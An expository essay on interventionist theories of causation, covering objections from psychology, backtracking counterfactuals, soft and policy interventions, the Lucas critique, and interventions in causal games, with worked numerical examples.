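The philosopher John Campbell thinks this goes wrong if the intervention is surgical. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology* (2007), discusses the problem under the name of rational causation, the question of how reasons can be causes. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, traces it to the requirement that interventions be surgical. Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

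1. An intention causes an action if an intervention on the intention would change the action.
2. An intervention takes full control of its variable, so the variable's usual causes no longer affect it. (This is Woodward's condition M1.)
3. The usual causes of an intention include the person's own reasons.
4. An intervention on an intention therefore suspends the person's rational control over it.
5. When we say that someone's intention caused an action, we normally mean an intention that was under the person's rational control.
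6. The surgical test is therefore a test of the wrong thing, and the account needs amending before we apply it to psychology.

Suppose a neurosurgeon implants in the gardener an intention to water the lawn at six o'clock. At five the gardener hears that heavy rain is on the way. Normally the forecast would change the gardener's plan, but the implanted intention doesn't depend on reasons, so the gardener waters the lawn in the rain. The gardener would probably feel that the intention belonged to somebody else.

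Woodward's account provides an answer to this. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, contrasts theories on which a cause makes a difference to its effect with theories on which a cause is connected to its effect by a process. Interventionism is of the first kind. On this view, whether the intention makes a difference to the watering and whether the gardener's reasons make a difference to the intention are separate questions. Surgery on the intention answers only the first. To answer the second, one can intervene on the reasons, for instance by changing the weather forecast the gardener hears. Similarly, a hospital trial that replaces the doctors' judgement with a coin toss is meant to test the treatment, not to explain how doctors choose.

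This reply works as long as an implanted intention leads to action in the same way as an ordinary one, which is the modularity assumption again. That is plausible for pressing a button within the next second but less so for a week-long plan, because people carry out long plans partly by revising them, and the gardener can't revise this one. Campbell's objection therefore seems strongest for the intentions that involve the most reasoning.

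According to the review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, Campbell argues in his 2020 book that we have a conception of causal mental processes, such as the train of thought that leads someone to accept a job offer, and that we can follow these processes by imagining ourselves in the other person's place. If so, knowing what would happen under every possible intervention might leave out something we want from a psychological explanation.

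### Changing one state of mind at a time

Campbell's argument grants that an experimenter could set one intention and nothing else. Eronen, in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, doubts that this is feasible. He argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be soft and also "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Suppose a therapist persuades a patient that her friends enjoy her company. The conversation may change her belief, improve her mood and make her less anxious about parties, and how much each changes will depend on what she thought before. If she then goes out more, the therapist can't tell which change was responsible.

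Eronen adds that experimenters can realistically control psychological variables only in groups, and that findings about groups don't allow inferences about individuals. Suppose a pep talk raises the test scores of half the participants by 10 points and lowers those of the other half by 10. The average effect is zero, even though the talk changed every participant's score.

Eronen concludes that there are no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. This seems too strong for interventions with only one of these properties. The hospital's order was soft, but its effect was easy to calculate for anyone who knew which patients had refused. Pearl's answer to Cartwright covers fat-handed interventions, as long as the model includes everything they change. But both solutions need separate measurements of what changed, which are hard to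 get for beliefs, moods and anxieties, so Eronen's worry is still a serious one for psychology.

This worry is about evidence. Eronen does think that beliefs and desires can be causes, and he defends this in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Critics object that such beliefs would be abstract objects that can't influence behaviour, and that the brain is the real cause. An interventionist can reply that a belief is a cause if changing it would change what the agent does.

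### Minds and their physical basis

Another objection would apply even if experimenters had perfect tools. Many philosophers hold that mental states are distinct from brain states but supervene on them, which means that two people can't differ mentally without also differing physically. Michael Baumgartner argues that this rules out ideal interventions on the mind. To change an intention, an experimenter has to change the brain state beneath it. That brain state also influences behaviour by a route that bypasses the intention, which violates Woodward's condition M2. No intervention on an intention can therefore meet Woodward's conditions, so the interventionist test never shows that an intention caused anything.

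Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2018), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, extend the point to all higher-level phenomena that supervene on their underlying mechanisms without being reducible to them. They propose a weaker kind of surgery, which they call horizontal, to analyse how mechanisms make up a phenomenon. This is a different question from what the phenomenon causes.

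One of Woodward's two replies, in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), addresses an older argument that if a brain state is enough to produce an action, the intention plays no part in causing it. Woodward points out that many different patterns of firing neurons can underlie the same intention to reach for something. If one of these patterns had not occurred, another might have, and the arm would have moved in the same way. The movement depends on whether the pattern is one of those that underlie the intention, so it is reasonable to call the intention a cause.

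Woodward's reply to Baumgartner is to adjust the conditions so that an intervention on a mental state may also change whatever that state supervenes on. This seems sensible in the case of a shopping bill. Nobody can change the total while keeping every item's price and quantity the same, yet the total determines whether the customer has enough cash. The fact that the items always change along with the total would be an odd reason to deny this.

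Under the adjusted conditions, however, no experiment can separate what an intention contributes from what its physical basis contributes, because the two always change together. Someone who believes that only the brain state has any influence will expect the same results as Woodward. His proposal gives a sensible rule for using the word "cause", but it can't refute that view.

If a causal graph has separate nodes for an intention and a brain state, do(intention = x) changes the intention and leaves the brain state as it was. This is impossible if the intention supervenes on the brain state, just as a person's age on a given day can't change while their date of birth stays the same. The modeller can avoid the contradiction by including only one of the two nodes.

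### What would have had to be different

An implanted intention does not depend on the agent's reasons. We can also imagine a different choice without changing the agent's decision rule, by supposing that the circumstances were different. This is called a backtracking counterfactual because we reason back from the imagined choice to its causes.

*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a simple case where surgery and backtracking give different answers. A stop signal in a factory comes on and halts two production lines, A and B. Would line B have kept running if line A had? Under surgery the answer is no, because the intervention sets line A to running but leaves the signal on, so line B still stops. Under backtracking the answer is yes, because line A would have kept running only if there had been no signal, and without the signal line B would have kept running too.

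Most philosophers have followed David Lewis in preferring the first reading. Lewis imagined a "small miracle" that makes the event happen without changing the past, and Pearl replaced the miracle with surgery on an equation. But *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) cites several psychological studies in which people switch between the two readings depending on the context. It also quotes Woodward, who considers backtracking appropriate for diagnosis and for asking how the past would have had to differ, and surgery for asking whether one thing causes another.

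Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a general way to calculate backtracking counterfactuals in a structural causal model. Surgery and backtracking both start by inferring the background variables from what actually happened. Surgery then keeps those variables fixed and replaces an equation, whereas backtracking keeps all the equations and changes the background variables to values, close to the real ones, that would have produced the imagined event.

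Their worked example has three equations, to which we can add a story about a student. A tutor gives a certain amount of help. The student's effort equals help plus motivation, and the exam mark equals help plus effort plus luck. Help was 1, effort was 2 and the mark was 2, so motivation must have been 1 and luck −1. What would have happened if the student's effort had been 3? Luck stays at −1 throughout:

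| | Help | Motivation | Effort | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Surgery on effort | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking to motivation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking to help | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtracking to both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

In the surgery row, effort no longer equals help plus motivation, and nothing explains why the student worked harder. In each backtracking row, a change in help, motivation or both explains the extra effort, and the student responds to them just as before. Backtracking therefore avoids Campbell's objection, because the agent still makes the imagined choice in the usual way. But backtracking gives three different marks here, and the change could be split between help and motivation in infinitely many other ways.

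Getting a single answer requires a measure of how far each imagined background is from the real one. Liu and colleagues choose the background with the smallest squared change. For the student this is the equal split, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while changing only one factor gives 1² = 1. If the facts leave the real background uncertain, their method moves the whole probability distribution over possible backgrounds as short a distance as it can. They describe the distance measure as a modelling choice, and the answer can depend even on the units. If we measure help in minutes instead of hours, the same change in help is a much larger number, so the method will attribute nearly all the extra effort to motivation.

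de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, let the modeller decide which background factors may change. If only motivation may change, the student's mark is 3. If only help may change, it is 4. If only luck may change, the question has no answer, because no amount of luck in the exam could have made the student work harder beforehand. This is useful when some factors are fixed in practice, such as a person's age or place of birth.

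de Aguas and Jullum also work out when an intervention on some variable in the model would reproduce a backtracking answer. The effects of the changed background must all pass through that variable. If motivation changes, setting effort to 3 gives the right mark, because motivation affects the mark only through effort. If help changes, setting effort is not enough, since help also raises the mark directly. The variable's new value must also not carry hidden information about how the outcome will respond to it, as the gamblers' inclinations did in the casino.

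They associate backtracking with diagnosis and surgery with advice about what to do, and the student's case shows why the distinction matters. If more help had led the student to work harder, the mark would have been 4. But a student who puts in the extra effort without the extra help should expect a 3.

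## Replacing a policy when nobody else responds

Advice about what to do often takes the form of a rule, such as "treat only severe cases". A do-intervention can't express such a rule, but a soft intervention can, because it gives the variable a new mechanism instead of a constant. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, distinguish two main kinds:

- A **conditional** intervention sets X = g(Z), a fixed function of other variables Z. "Treat only severe cases" is an example.
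- A **stochastic** intervention draws X from a new distribution P*(x | z), as when a trial assigns treatment by coin toss.

The new mechanism doesn't have to depend on the old causes. In one of their examples, students currently seek tutoring if they are motivated, and a school plans to make it compulsory for students with low grades and unavailable to everyone else. The graph loses the arrow from motivation to tutoring and gains one from grades. The main restriction is that Z, the variables the new mechanism uses to set X, can't include anything downstream of X, because that would create a loop. For example, a hospital can't decide whom to treat based on who later recovers.

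Other soft interventions keep the old causes and change only how X responds to them. Correa and Bareinboim consider a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%. Each young person's probability of smoking falls to a tenth of what it was, but it still depends on causes such as friends and schooling. In 1994, Pearl described a related action that sets X to x if some condition holds and otherwise leaves the usual mechanism in place. In the modified-value policies that de Aguas and Jullum use, the new value of X can depend on the value it would have had without the policy, as when every smoker gives up a third of their usual cigarettes.

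The do-operator removes a factor from the factorisation, whereas a soft intervention replaces it:

P(v₁, …, vₙ; σ_X) = P*(x | z) × ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), with the product taken over every variable except X

Here σ_X stands for the new mechanism. If P* gives probability 1 to a single value whatever Z is, the formula reduces to the truncated factorisation, so a do-intervention is a limiting case of a soft one.

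For the hospital, where half of the patients are severe cases, every option amounts to a pair of treatment probabilities:

| Intervention on treatment | Probability of treatment if severe | Probability of treatment if mild | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' present practice) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| do(treated) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| do(untreated) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
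| Treat all severe cases, let doctors decide on mild ones | 1 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Treat only severe cases | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The best policy is to treat only severe cases. A hospital that compared only the two do-interventions would treat everybody, and five fewer patients per hundred would recover. Randomising without regard to severity doesn't help either, because treating each patient with probability p gives a recovery rate of 0.50 + 0.05p, which is never more than 0.55.

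### Pearl's reduction

Pearl showed in the same 1994 paper that the effect of a conditional intervention can be calculated from the effects of ordinary do-interventions. The derivation has three steps:

1. Split the population by the value of Z: P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(y | do(X = g(Z)), z) × P(z | do(X = g(Z))).
2. Among people with Z = z, the rule simply sets X to the constant g(z). The first term is therefore P(y | do(x), z), with x = g(z).
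3. Z is not downstream of X, so controlling X does not change how common each value of Z is. The second term is therefore P(z).

The result is:

P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z), with x = g(z)

For "treat only severe cases", this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60. The first product comes from severe patients, who all receive treatment, and the second from mild patients, who receive none. A stochastic intervention needs one more average, over the values of X that the rule might draw:

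P(y | P*) = Σ_z Σ_x P(y | do(x), z) × P*(x | z) × P(z)

The formula requires the effect of treatment within each group, P(y | do(x), z), so a trial that reported only the overall rates of 0.55 and 0.50 would not be enough. Pearl notes that if data determine the effects of policies based on Z, they also determine the effect of do(x), since always choosing x is one such policy. However, data can determine the effect of do(x) without determining the effects of policies based on Z.

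Suppose that doctors are more likely to treat patients with a certain family history that isn't in the records. The family history also tends to cause a cough, as does a hidden lung condition that makes recovery less likely. Comparing all treated with all untreated patients gives the correct overall effect, because the family history affects recovery only through treatment. Suppose the hospital then wants to treat only patients who cough. Coughing patients without the family history are more likely to have the lung condition and less likely to have been treated, so comparing treated with untreated patients in this group makes the treatment look better than it is. The records don't contain enough information to correct this.

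*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) solved the general problem. It gives a test on the graph for whether observational data determine P(y | do(x), z), and an algorithm that returns the formula when they do. The data also have to cover the relevant cases. The hospital can evaluate any rule based on severity because its doctors have treated some mild patients and left some severe ones untreated. If they had always treated severe cases, the records would contain no evidence about what happens to severe patients without treatment.

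### Regime indicators

Pearl's extra node F, which is either "idle" or "do(x)", can also stand for a choice between whole policies. The statistician Philip Dawid has based an approach to causality on such nodes, which he calls regime indicators. A regime is a set of conditions under which the variables get their values, such as the doctors' ordinary practice or a new treatment rule. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid 2024) distinguishes the value a variable took from how it came to take that value, which the indicator represents. The indicator has no probability distribution, because it represents something that people choose or the modeller specifies.

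In the hospital's graph, F could have the values "ordinary practice", "treat everyone" and "treat only severe cases", with a single arrow from F to treatment. The missing arrows express the assumptions needed for the calculation. F has no arrow to severity, so the mix of severe and mild cases is the same in every regime. It also has no arrow to recovery, so patients with the same severity and treatment have the same chance of recovery in every regime.

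*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) argues that with these indicators, ordinary probability and decision analysis are enough and the do-operator is unnecessary. For the hospital, both methods give the same numbers. They differ more over variables that nobody can set. Pearl assumes that one could in principle intervene on every node, while Dawid adds indicators only where an intervention is meaningful and relevant. He could therefore include a patient's age in a graph without claiming anything about what would happen if someone changed it.

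With the do-operator, a modeller does not have to think of every action in advance and give each one its own node. Pearl pointed out this practical advantage in 1994 when discussing influence diagrams. An engineer can similarly use a circuit diagram to work out what will happen if someone replaces any one component, without having drawn a node for each replacement. The advantage is smaller for policies, because somebody has to specify the new rule anyway.

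### A calculus for changing regimes

Pearl's do-calculus was not designed for arbitrary soft interventions. Correa and Bareinboim provide a counterpart, the σ-calculus, whose three rules work roughly as follows:

- **Rule 1** adds or removes an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, given what else is known, under the policy in force.
- **Rule 2** replaces one policy for a variable with another when the formula conditions on that variable's value. This is allowed if the variable and the outcome are related only through the variable's own effects, given what else is known.
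- **Rule 3** replaces one policy with another when the formula does not condition on the variable's value. This is allowed if the variable has no influence on the outcome in question, again given what else is known.

To find the recovery rate under "treat only severe cases" from its existing records, the hospital can write it as a sum of products of three probabilities under the new policy: recovery given treatment and severity, treatment given severity, and severity. By Rule 2, it can take the first term from the records, since treatment and recovery have no common cause other than severity. By Rule 3, it can do the same for the third term, since treatment does not influence severity. The policy specifies the second term, and the result is again 0.60.

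The calculus adds two precautions that are easy to miss when working with the do-operator. The first is to keep track of whether a formula conditions on treatment, which do(x) does automatically. Under do(treated), every patient receives treatment, so learning that a particular patient was treated leaves the probability that they are a severe case at 0.5. Under "treat only severe cases", the same information raises that probability to 1.

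The other precaution is to check two graphs, one for each policy. A do-intervention only removes arrows, but a new policy can add them, as the tutoring rule did. An added arrow can make two previously independent variables dependent. Correa and Bareinboim report that Pearl and James Robins overlooked this in a well-known example in a 1995 paper and reached a wrong conclusion. If all the interventions are do-interventions, the σ-calculus reduces to the do-calculus.

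### Learning a better policy

Reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn a good policy, often by trial and error. In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues define a policy intervention, do(π), as replacing the mechanism that previously controlled the actions with the decision rules in π and leaving every other equation the same.

In one of their examples, a shop's stockroom is either full or empty each day, and the manager decides whether to order more goods. On 90% of days a hidden factor, which they call operation error, affects both what the manager orders and which order would be profitable. Under the equations, the manager always makes the wrong choice, like the gamblers in the casino, and the shop makes a profit only on the 10% of days when a change in prices reverses the result. If a profitable day is worth 1 and each day counts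 0.9 times as much as the one before, the manager's policy is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

The manager's records show a 10% chance of profit for every combination of stock level and order, which wrongly makes ordering look irrelevant. Suppose a program takes over and orders goods exactly when the stockroom is full, which is usually the right choice in this invented shop. The chance of profit rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per day, and the policy is worth 8.2. A program that could see what the manager was about to do, and did the opposite, would make a profit on 90% of days, for a total of 9.

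A learner may also have to choose which variables to control. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* studies problems in which an action specifies both the variables to set and their values, and the causal graph helps to rule out some actions before the learner tries them. For example, if an advertisement affects sales only through the number of visitors, and the learner can set that number directly, it does not need to test actions that set both. Bareinboim and colleagues extend the choice to soft interventions, where the learner also selects which variables its policy observes.

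They deliberately leave out interactions between agents and treat any other agents as part of the environment. This is reasonable for a stockroom, but would be less reasonable if a supplier noticed the program's ordering rule and changed its prices in response.

### When the rule changes more than the treatment

The reduction gives Pearl's side a strong reply to the complaint that real policies are not do-interventions, because a policy is a mixture of do-interventions, with the rule determining which ones each group receives and how often. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, prove more generally that the effect of any conditional or stochastic intervention, even on several variables at once, can be written in terms of do-interventions. So once we know the effects of the do-interventions within each group, we can evaluate a new policy by averaging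 them.

The reply holds only if changing the policy changes no other mechanism. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment* (2010) calls this condition simple stability and gives an example where it may fail. When researchers select pupils for extra tutoring at home, the pupils and their families face procedures and expectations that they would not have faced if the pupils had asked for it themselves, so the same hours of tutoring may have a different effect. Data from one regime can never establish stability, because stability is a claim about how different regimes are related.

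The third step of Pearl's derivation is especially vulnerable because it relies on Z not being downstream of X, but Z could still be downstream of the *rule* for X. For example, a patient's treatment today can't affect what they told the doctor yesterday, but they might have answered differently if they knew how the hospital would use their answer.

Suppose the doctors judge severity by what patients tell them, and everyone has answered honestly until now. The hospital announces that it will treat only patients who report severe symptoms. Half of the mild patients wrongly believe the treatment would help them, so they exaggerate their symptoms. All the severe patients and half of the mild ones now receive treatment, just as when half of the mild patients refused the hospital's order. The recovery rate is therefore 0.575 again, instead of the 0.60 the formula predicted.

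Updating the share of patients who report severe symptoms isn't enough to correct the prediction. That share is now 75%, and putting it into the formula with the old recovery rates gives 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is too low. A third of the patients who now report severe symptoms are really mild cases, which raises the recovery rate among treated patients from 0.50 to about 0.53. Both P(z) and P(y | do(x), z) have changed, although the treatment works exactly as it did before on any given patient.

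In a graph with separate nodes for true severity and reported severity, the regime indicator needs a second arrow, to the report. With this arrow and the new reporting habits, the factorisation gives 0.575. But the old records contain only honest reports, so the hospital can't learn from them how many patients will exaggerate. It would have to work this out from what the patients want and what they know about the rule. If the hospital applied the rule without warning to reports it had already collected, nobody could adapt, and the original prediction of 0.60 would be correct.

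## Replacing a policy when other agents respond

The patients who exaggerated their symptoms did so because they knew about the hospital's new rule. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that people respond to government policy in much the same way. Economists at the time estimated equations for consumption, investment and prices from past data, then used them to calculate what a new policy would do. Lucas agreed that these models were good at short-term forecasting, but thought they were useless for comparing policies. The equations summarise people's decision rules, which people choose partly in response to what they expect the government to do.

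The standard approach described the economy with an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the government's policy, e is a random shock and θ is a list of numbers estimated from data. Economists changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government sets x.

His example of consumer spending can be worked through with invented figures. A worker spends what she expects to earn on average, giving a weight of 0.05 to this year and 0.95 to all later years together. In her experience, 30% of any unexplained change in her income lasts. If she gets an unexplained extra £100, she therefore spends 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30 = £33.50 more this year, and an economist who watches her for long enough will estimate this correctly. The government then cuts her taxes by £100. She will spend £100 more if it tells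 her the cut is permanent, but only £5 more if it tells her the cut is for one year. The economist's equation gives £33.50 in both cases, which is right only if nobody tells her which kind of cut it is.

The errors can be large. Lucas looked at an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new machines. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects on the assumption that firms expect any credit to last for ever. Suppose a machine costs £100, the credit is 10%, capital costs 14% a year, and machines lose 15% of their value each year. What matters to a firm is the cost of using the machine for a year, which is the price plus the cost of capital, minus what the machine is worth afterwards:

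| Credit this year | Credit next year | Price plus cost of capital | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | £114.00 | £85.00 | £29.00 |
| Yes | Yes | £102.60 | £76.50 | £26.10 |
| Yes | No | £102.60 | £85.00 | £17.60 |
| No | Yes | £114.00 | £76.50 | £37.50 |

A used machine is worth less if there is a credit next year, because buyers can then get new ones at a discount. Introducing a permanent credit lowers the cost of using a machine for a year by £2.90. If firms know that the credit comes and goes every year, its return lowers the cost from £37.50 to £17.60, a reduction about seven times as large. For a credit that appears every five years or so and lasts for one, Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5. He added that it would probably be somewhat lower if firms took more than a year to adjust.

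His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Sellers who see the price of their own product rise can't tell at first whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more. In past data, output therefore rises with inflation. But if the government keeps inflation high, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Keynesian economists later questioned whether such shifts explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

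Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a policy only if it followed a known rule. If a government changes course without explanation, people find out gradually, and nobody can predict how they will adjust. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

### Giving mechanisms their own nodes

By writing θ(λ), Lucas made one mechanism depend on another. An ordinary causal graph has no place for this, because its arrows run only between variables. Hammond and colleagues therefore add the mechanisms to the graph as nodes. For the job market example, in which a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to hire, this takes four steps:

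1. **Draw the ordinary graph** of temperament, the two decisions and the two utilities.
2. **Add a mechanism variable for each of the five variables**, with an arrow into it. For temperament, the value of the mechanism variable is the share of workers who are hard-working. For each utility it is a table of payoffs, and for each decision it is the agent's decision rule.
3. **Draw arrows into the decision rules** from the other mechanism variables that matter to the agent's choice. The firm's rule depends on its payoffs, the share of hard workers and the worker's rule. The worker's rule depends on the worker's payoffs and the firm's rule, but not on the firm's payoffs, because they make no difference to a worker who already knows how the firm hires.
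4. **Specify a rationality relation for each decision rule.** This lists the rules an agent might choose, such as all its best responses, for each combination of values of the mechanism variables with arrows into its rule.

In the third step, an arrow also runs from the share of hard workers to the worker's rule, because if no workers were lazy, any plan for what to do if lazy would count as a best response.

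The result is a mechanised graph. The worker's rule and the firm's rule have arrows to each other, so the mechanism variables form a loop, although the ordinary variables still do not.

The fourth step uses a relation instead of a function because an agent may have several equally good rules. Hammond and colleagues use the term "rational outcome" for a set of decision rules that satisfies all the relations at once. If every agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Each equilibrium turns the game into an ordinary causal model with its own answer to any question. We can list the answers, give the highest and lowest, or ask whether something is true in every equilibrium.

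### Three ways to play the job market

Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and a degree subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

If an applicant is hard-working with probability h, the firm expects 3h − 2(1 − h) from hiring and −h from rejecting, so hiring is better whenever h is above one third. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium:

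| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Chance of a job with a degree | Chance of a job without one | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degrees | Nobody | Any probability q | 1 | 5 |
| Some degrees | Half of the hard workers | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All degrees | Everybody | 1 | At most 0.6 | 3.5 |

In the no-degrees equilibrium, the firm hires everyone, since a random applicant is hard-working with probability one half. Its rule for applicants with degrees could be anything, because no applicant has one.

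In the some-degrees equilibrium, a third of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. Hard workers can expect 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without, so they are indifferent too. Lazy workers would get only 3 with a degree, so they don't get one.

In the equilibrium where every worker gets a degree, the firm learns nothing from a degree. Workers still pay for one because the firm would often reject an applicant without it.

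If we learn that a worker went to university, we can rule out the no-degrees equilibrium, and the worker's expected utility is either 4 or 3.5. If we learn that the worker's *decision rule* is to go to university whatever their temperament, only the all-degrees equilibrium is left, and their expected utility is 3.5.

### Forced degrees, in secret and in the open

Suppose somebody forces every worker to get a degree. If the firm doesn't know about this, it is a post-policy intervention, and the firm keeps the rule it already had. If the firm knows before it settles its rule, it is a pre-policy intervention, and the firm can adapt. To find the effect of a post-policy intervention, we solve the game and then change it, whereas for a pre-policy intervention we change the game and then solve it:

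- **Post-policy:** { Pᵖ(y | do(x)) : p is a rational outcome of the original game }
- **Pre-policy:** { Pᵖ(y) : p is a rational outcome of the changed game }

Pᵖ denotes the probabilities when agents follow the decision rules in p. In the mechanised graph, secretly forcing the worker to get a degree is a do-intervention on the worker's decision. Forcing the degree openly sets the worker's decision *rule*, which affects the firm's rule through the arrow between them.

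Getting a degree lowers a worker's utility by 1.5 on average. If all workers get one without the firm knowing that their policy has changed, the result depends on the equilibrium. Under the some-degrees or all-degrees equilibrium, the firm hires them all and their expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Under the no-degrees equilibrium, it is 5q − 1.5, where q is the probability that the firm hires a worker with a degree. Hammond and colleagues list only −1.5 and 3.5 as answers, but q can be any probability, so every value in between is also possible. When q = 0, the utility is −1.5 because the firm rejects workers for having a degree.

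If the forced degrees are public knowledge, the firm knows that it can't infer temperament from a degree. It therefore hires everyone, and the only answer is 3.5.

Hammond and colleagues also consider a publicly announced lottery that sends each worker to university with probability one half. The firm again learns nothing from a degree, so it hires everyone, and a worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. We can't get this figure from an equilibrium in which workers already go to university with probability one half without the lottery, because no such equilibrium exists.

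The lottery could also be secret. The table compares all the cases, with r for the chance of a job without a degree in the all-degrees equilibrium, which is at most 0.6:

| Intervention | No degrees before | Some degrees before | All degrees before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Forced degree, secret | 5q − 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Forced degree, announced | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Lottery, secret | 2.5q + 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.5r + 1.75 |
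| Lottery, announced | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Workers never do worse in this example if the firm knows about the intervention, but this depends on the share of hard workers. Suppose only 30% of workers are hard workers, instead of 50%, so that a random applicant is no longer worth hiring. In one equilibrium, all the hard workers and six in seven of the lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires 40% of applicants with degrees and nobody else. Forcing everyone to get a degree now costs workers 1.7 on average. If the firm doesn't know about the intervention, it still hires 40% of them, so they can expect 0.4 × 5 − 1.7 = 0.3. If it does know, it hires nobody and they get −1.7.

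### What the firm knows

Hammond and colleagues stress that "pre-policy" and "post-policy" differ in what agents know when they make their decisions, although the terms suggest a difference in timing. Whether the intervention is secret or announced, the worker goes to university first, and the firm sees the degree before deciding. But in the secret case, the firm doesn't know that the worker had no choice.

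If officials force people to get degrees, the intervention is post-policy as long as the firm never finds out, even if it began years before the firm wrote its hiring rule. A law that takes effect in three years is pre-policy if the firm writes its rule today with the law in mind.

For a gardener alone in a garden, giving the sprinkler a new mechanism, which is a soft intervention, has the same effect as setting the sprinkler's mechanism variable, because no other agent's rule depends on that variable. In the job market, the two interventions can have very different effects.

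Hammond and colleagues also apply their method to a real proposal. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority wanted to ban home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Insurers would know about the ban when they set their prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. The model has two insurers, and each spends £206 to provide a policy that customers value at £296. Switching insurer costs customers £38 in time and trouble, and 28% of them never switch. Before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244, the most they can charge without losing customers.

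The regulator expected the ban to make customers better off on average. In the model, one insurer raises its price to £288 and the other to £250, and the average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23. Hammond and colleagues explain that insurers do better by exploiting the customers who never switch than by competing for the rest. They find that if the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both prices fall to £224 and customers gain.

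However, £288 and £250 don't seem to be equilibrium prices in this model. For a customer of the more expensive insurer, switching costs £250 + £38 = £288, the same as staying. If these customers stay, the cheaper insurer can win most of them by charging £249. If they switch, the more expensive insurer can keep them by charging £287. Either price cut would be profitable, so the predicted loss of £29 per customer is doubtful. It still seems right to treat the ban as a pre-policy intervention.

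### Interventions that only some agents see

So far, either everyone or no one has known about an intervention. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, allow each agent to know about some interventions and not others. For example, a worker may have a second job offer that the firm hasn't heard of, while the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker hasn't heard of. They build all interventions out of four basic ones:

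- giving an ordinary variable a new mechanism, which includes setting it to a value
- fixing a mechanism variable, or changing how an agent chooses its decision rule
- adding an ordinary variable
- removing an ordinary variable

Mishra and colleagues prove that any intervention on a causal game is some combination of these. They do so by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one, and then attaching the new rationality relations, so the proof doesn't show which changes anyone could make in practice.

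The order of the interventions affects both the final result and the version of the game each agent responds to. For example, setting X to a and then to b leaves it at b, while the reverse order leaves it at a. Mishra and colleagues arrange the interventions so that each agent's version of the game appears at some point in the sequence. At that point they find an equilibrium, fix the agent's policy, and then apply the remaining interventions. The sequence can include steps that undo earlier ones, so it can represent an agent who believes in a change that never happened. The interventions are all post-policy for an agent who settles its policy before any of them, and all pre-policy for one who does so after all of them.

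They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two prisoners, here Alice and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and the total is −4. Suppose somebody changes the game so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. The game Alice sees has two equilibria without randomising, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Mishra and colleagues assume she is equally likely to play her part in either. Bob doesn't know about the reward, so he defects. The expected total is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−4) = −4.5, so offering the reward has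 made the expected total worse.

The total would have stayed at −4 if neither prisoner had known about the reward, and would have been −4 or 0 if both had known. The result when only one prisoner knows is therefore worse than any possible outcome in those two cases, so we can't estimate it by averaging them.

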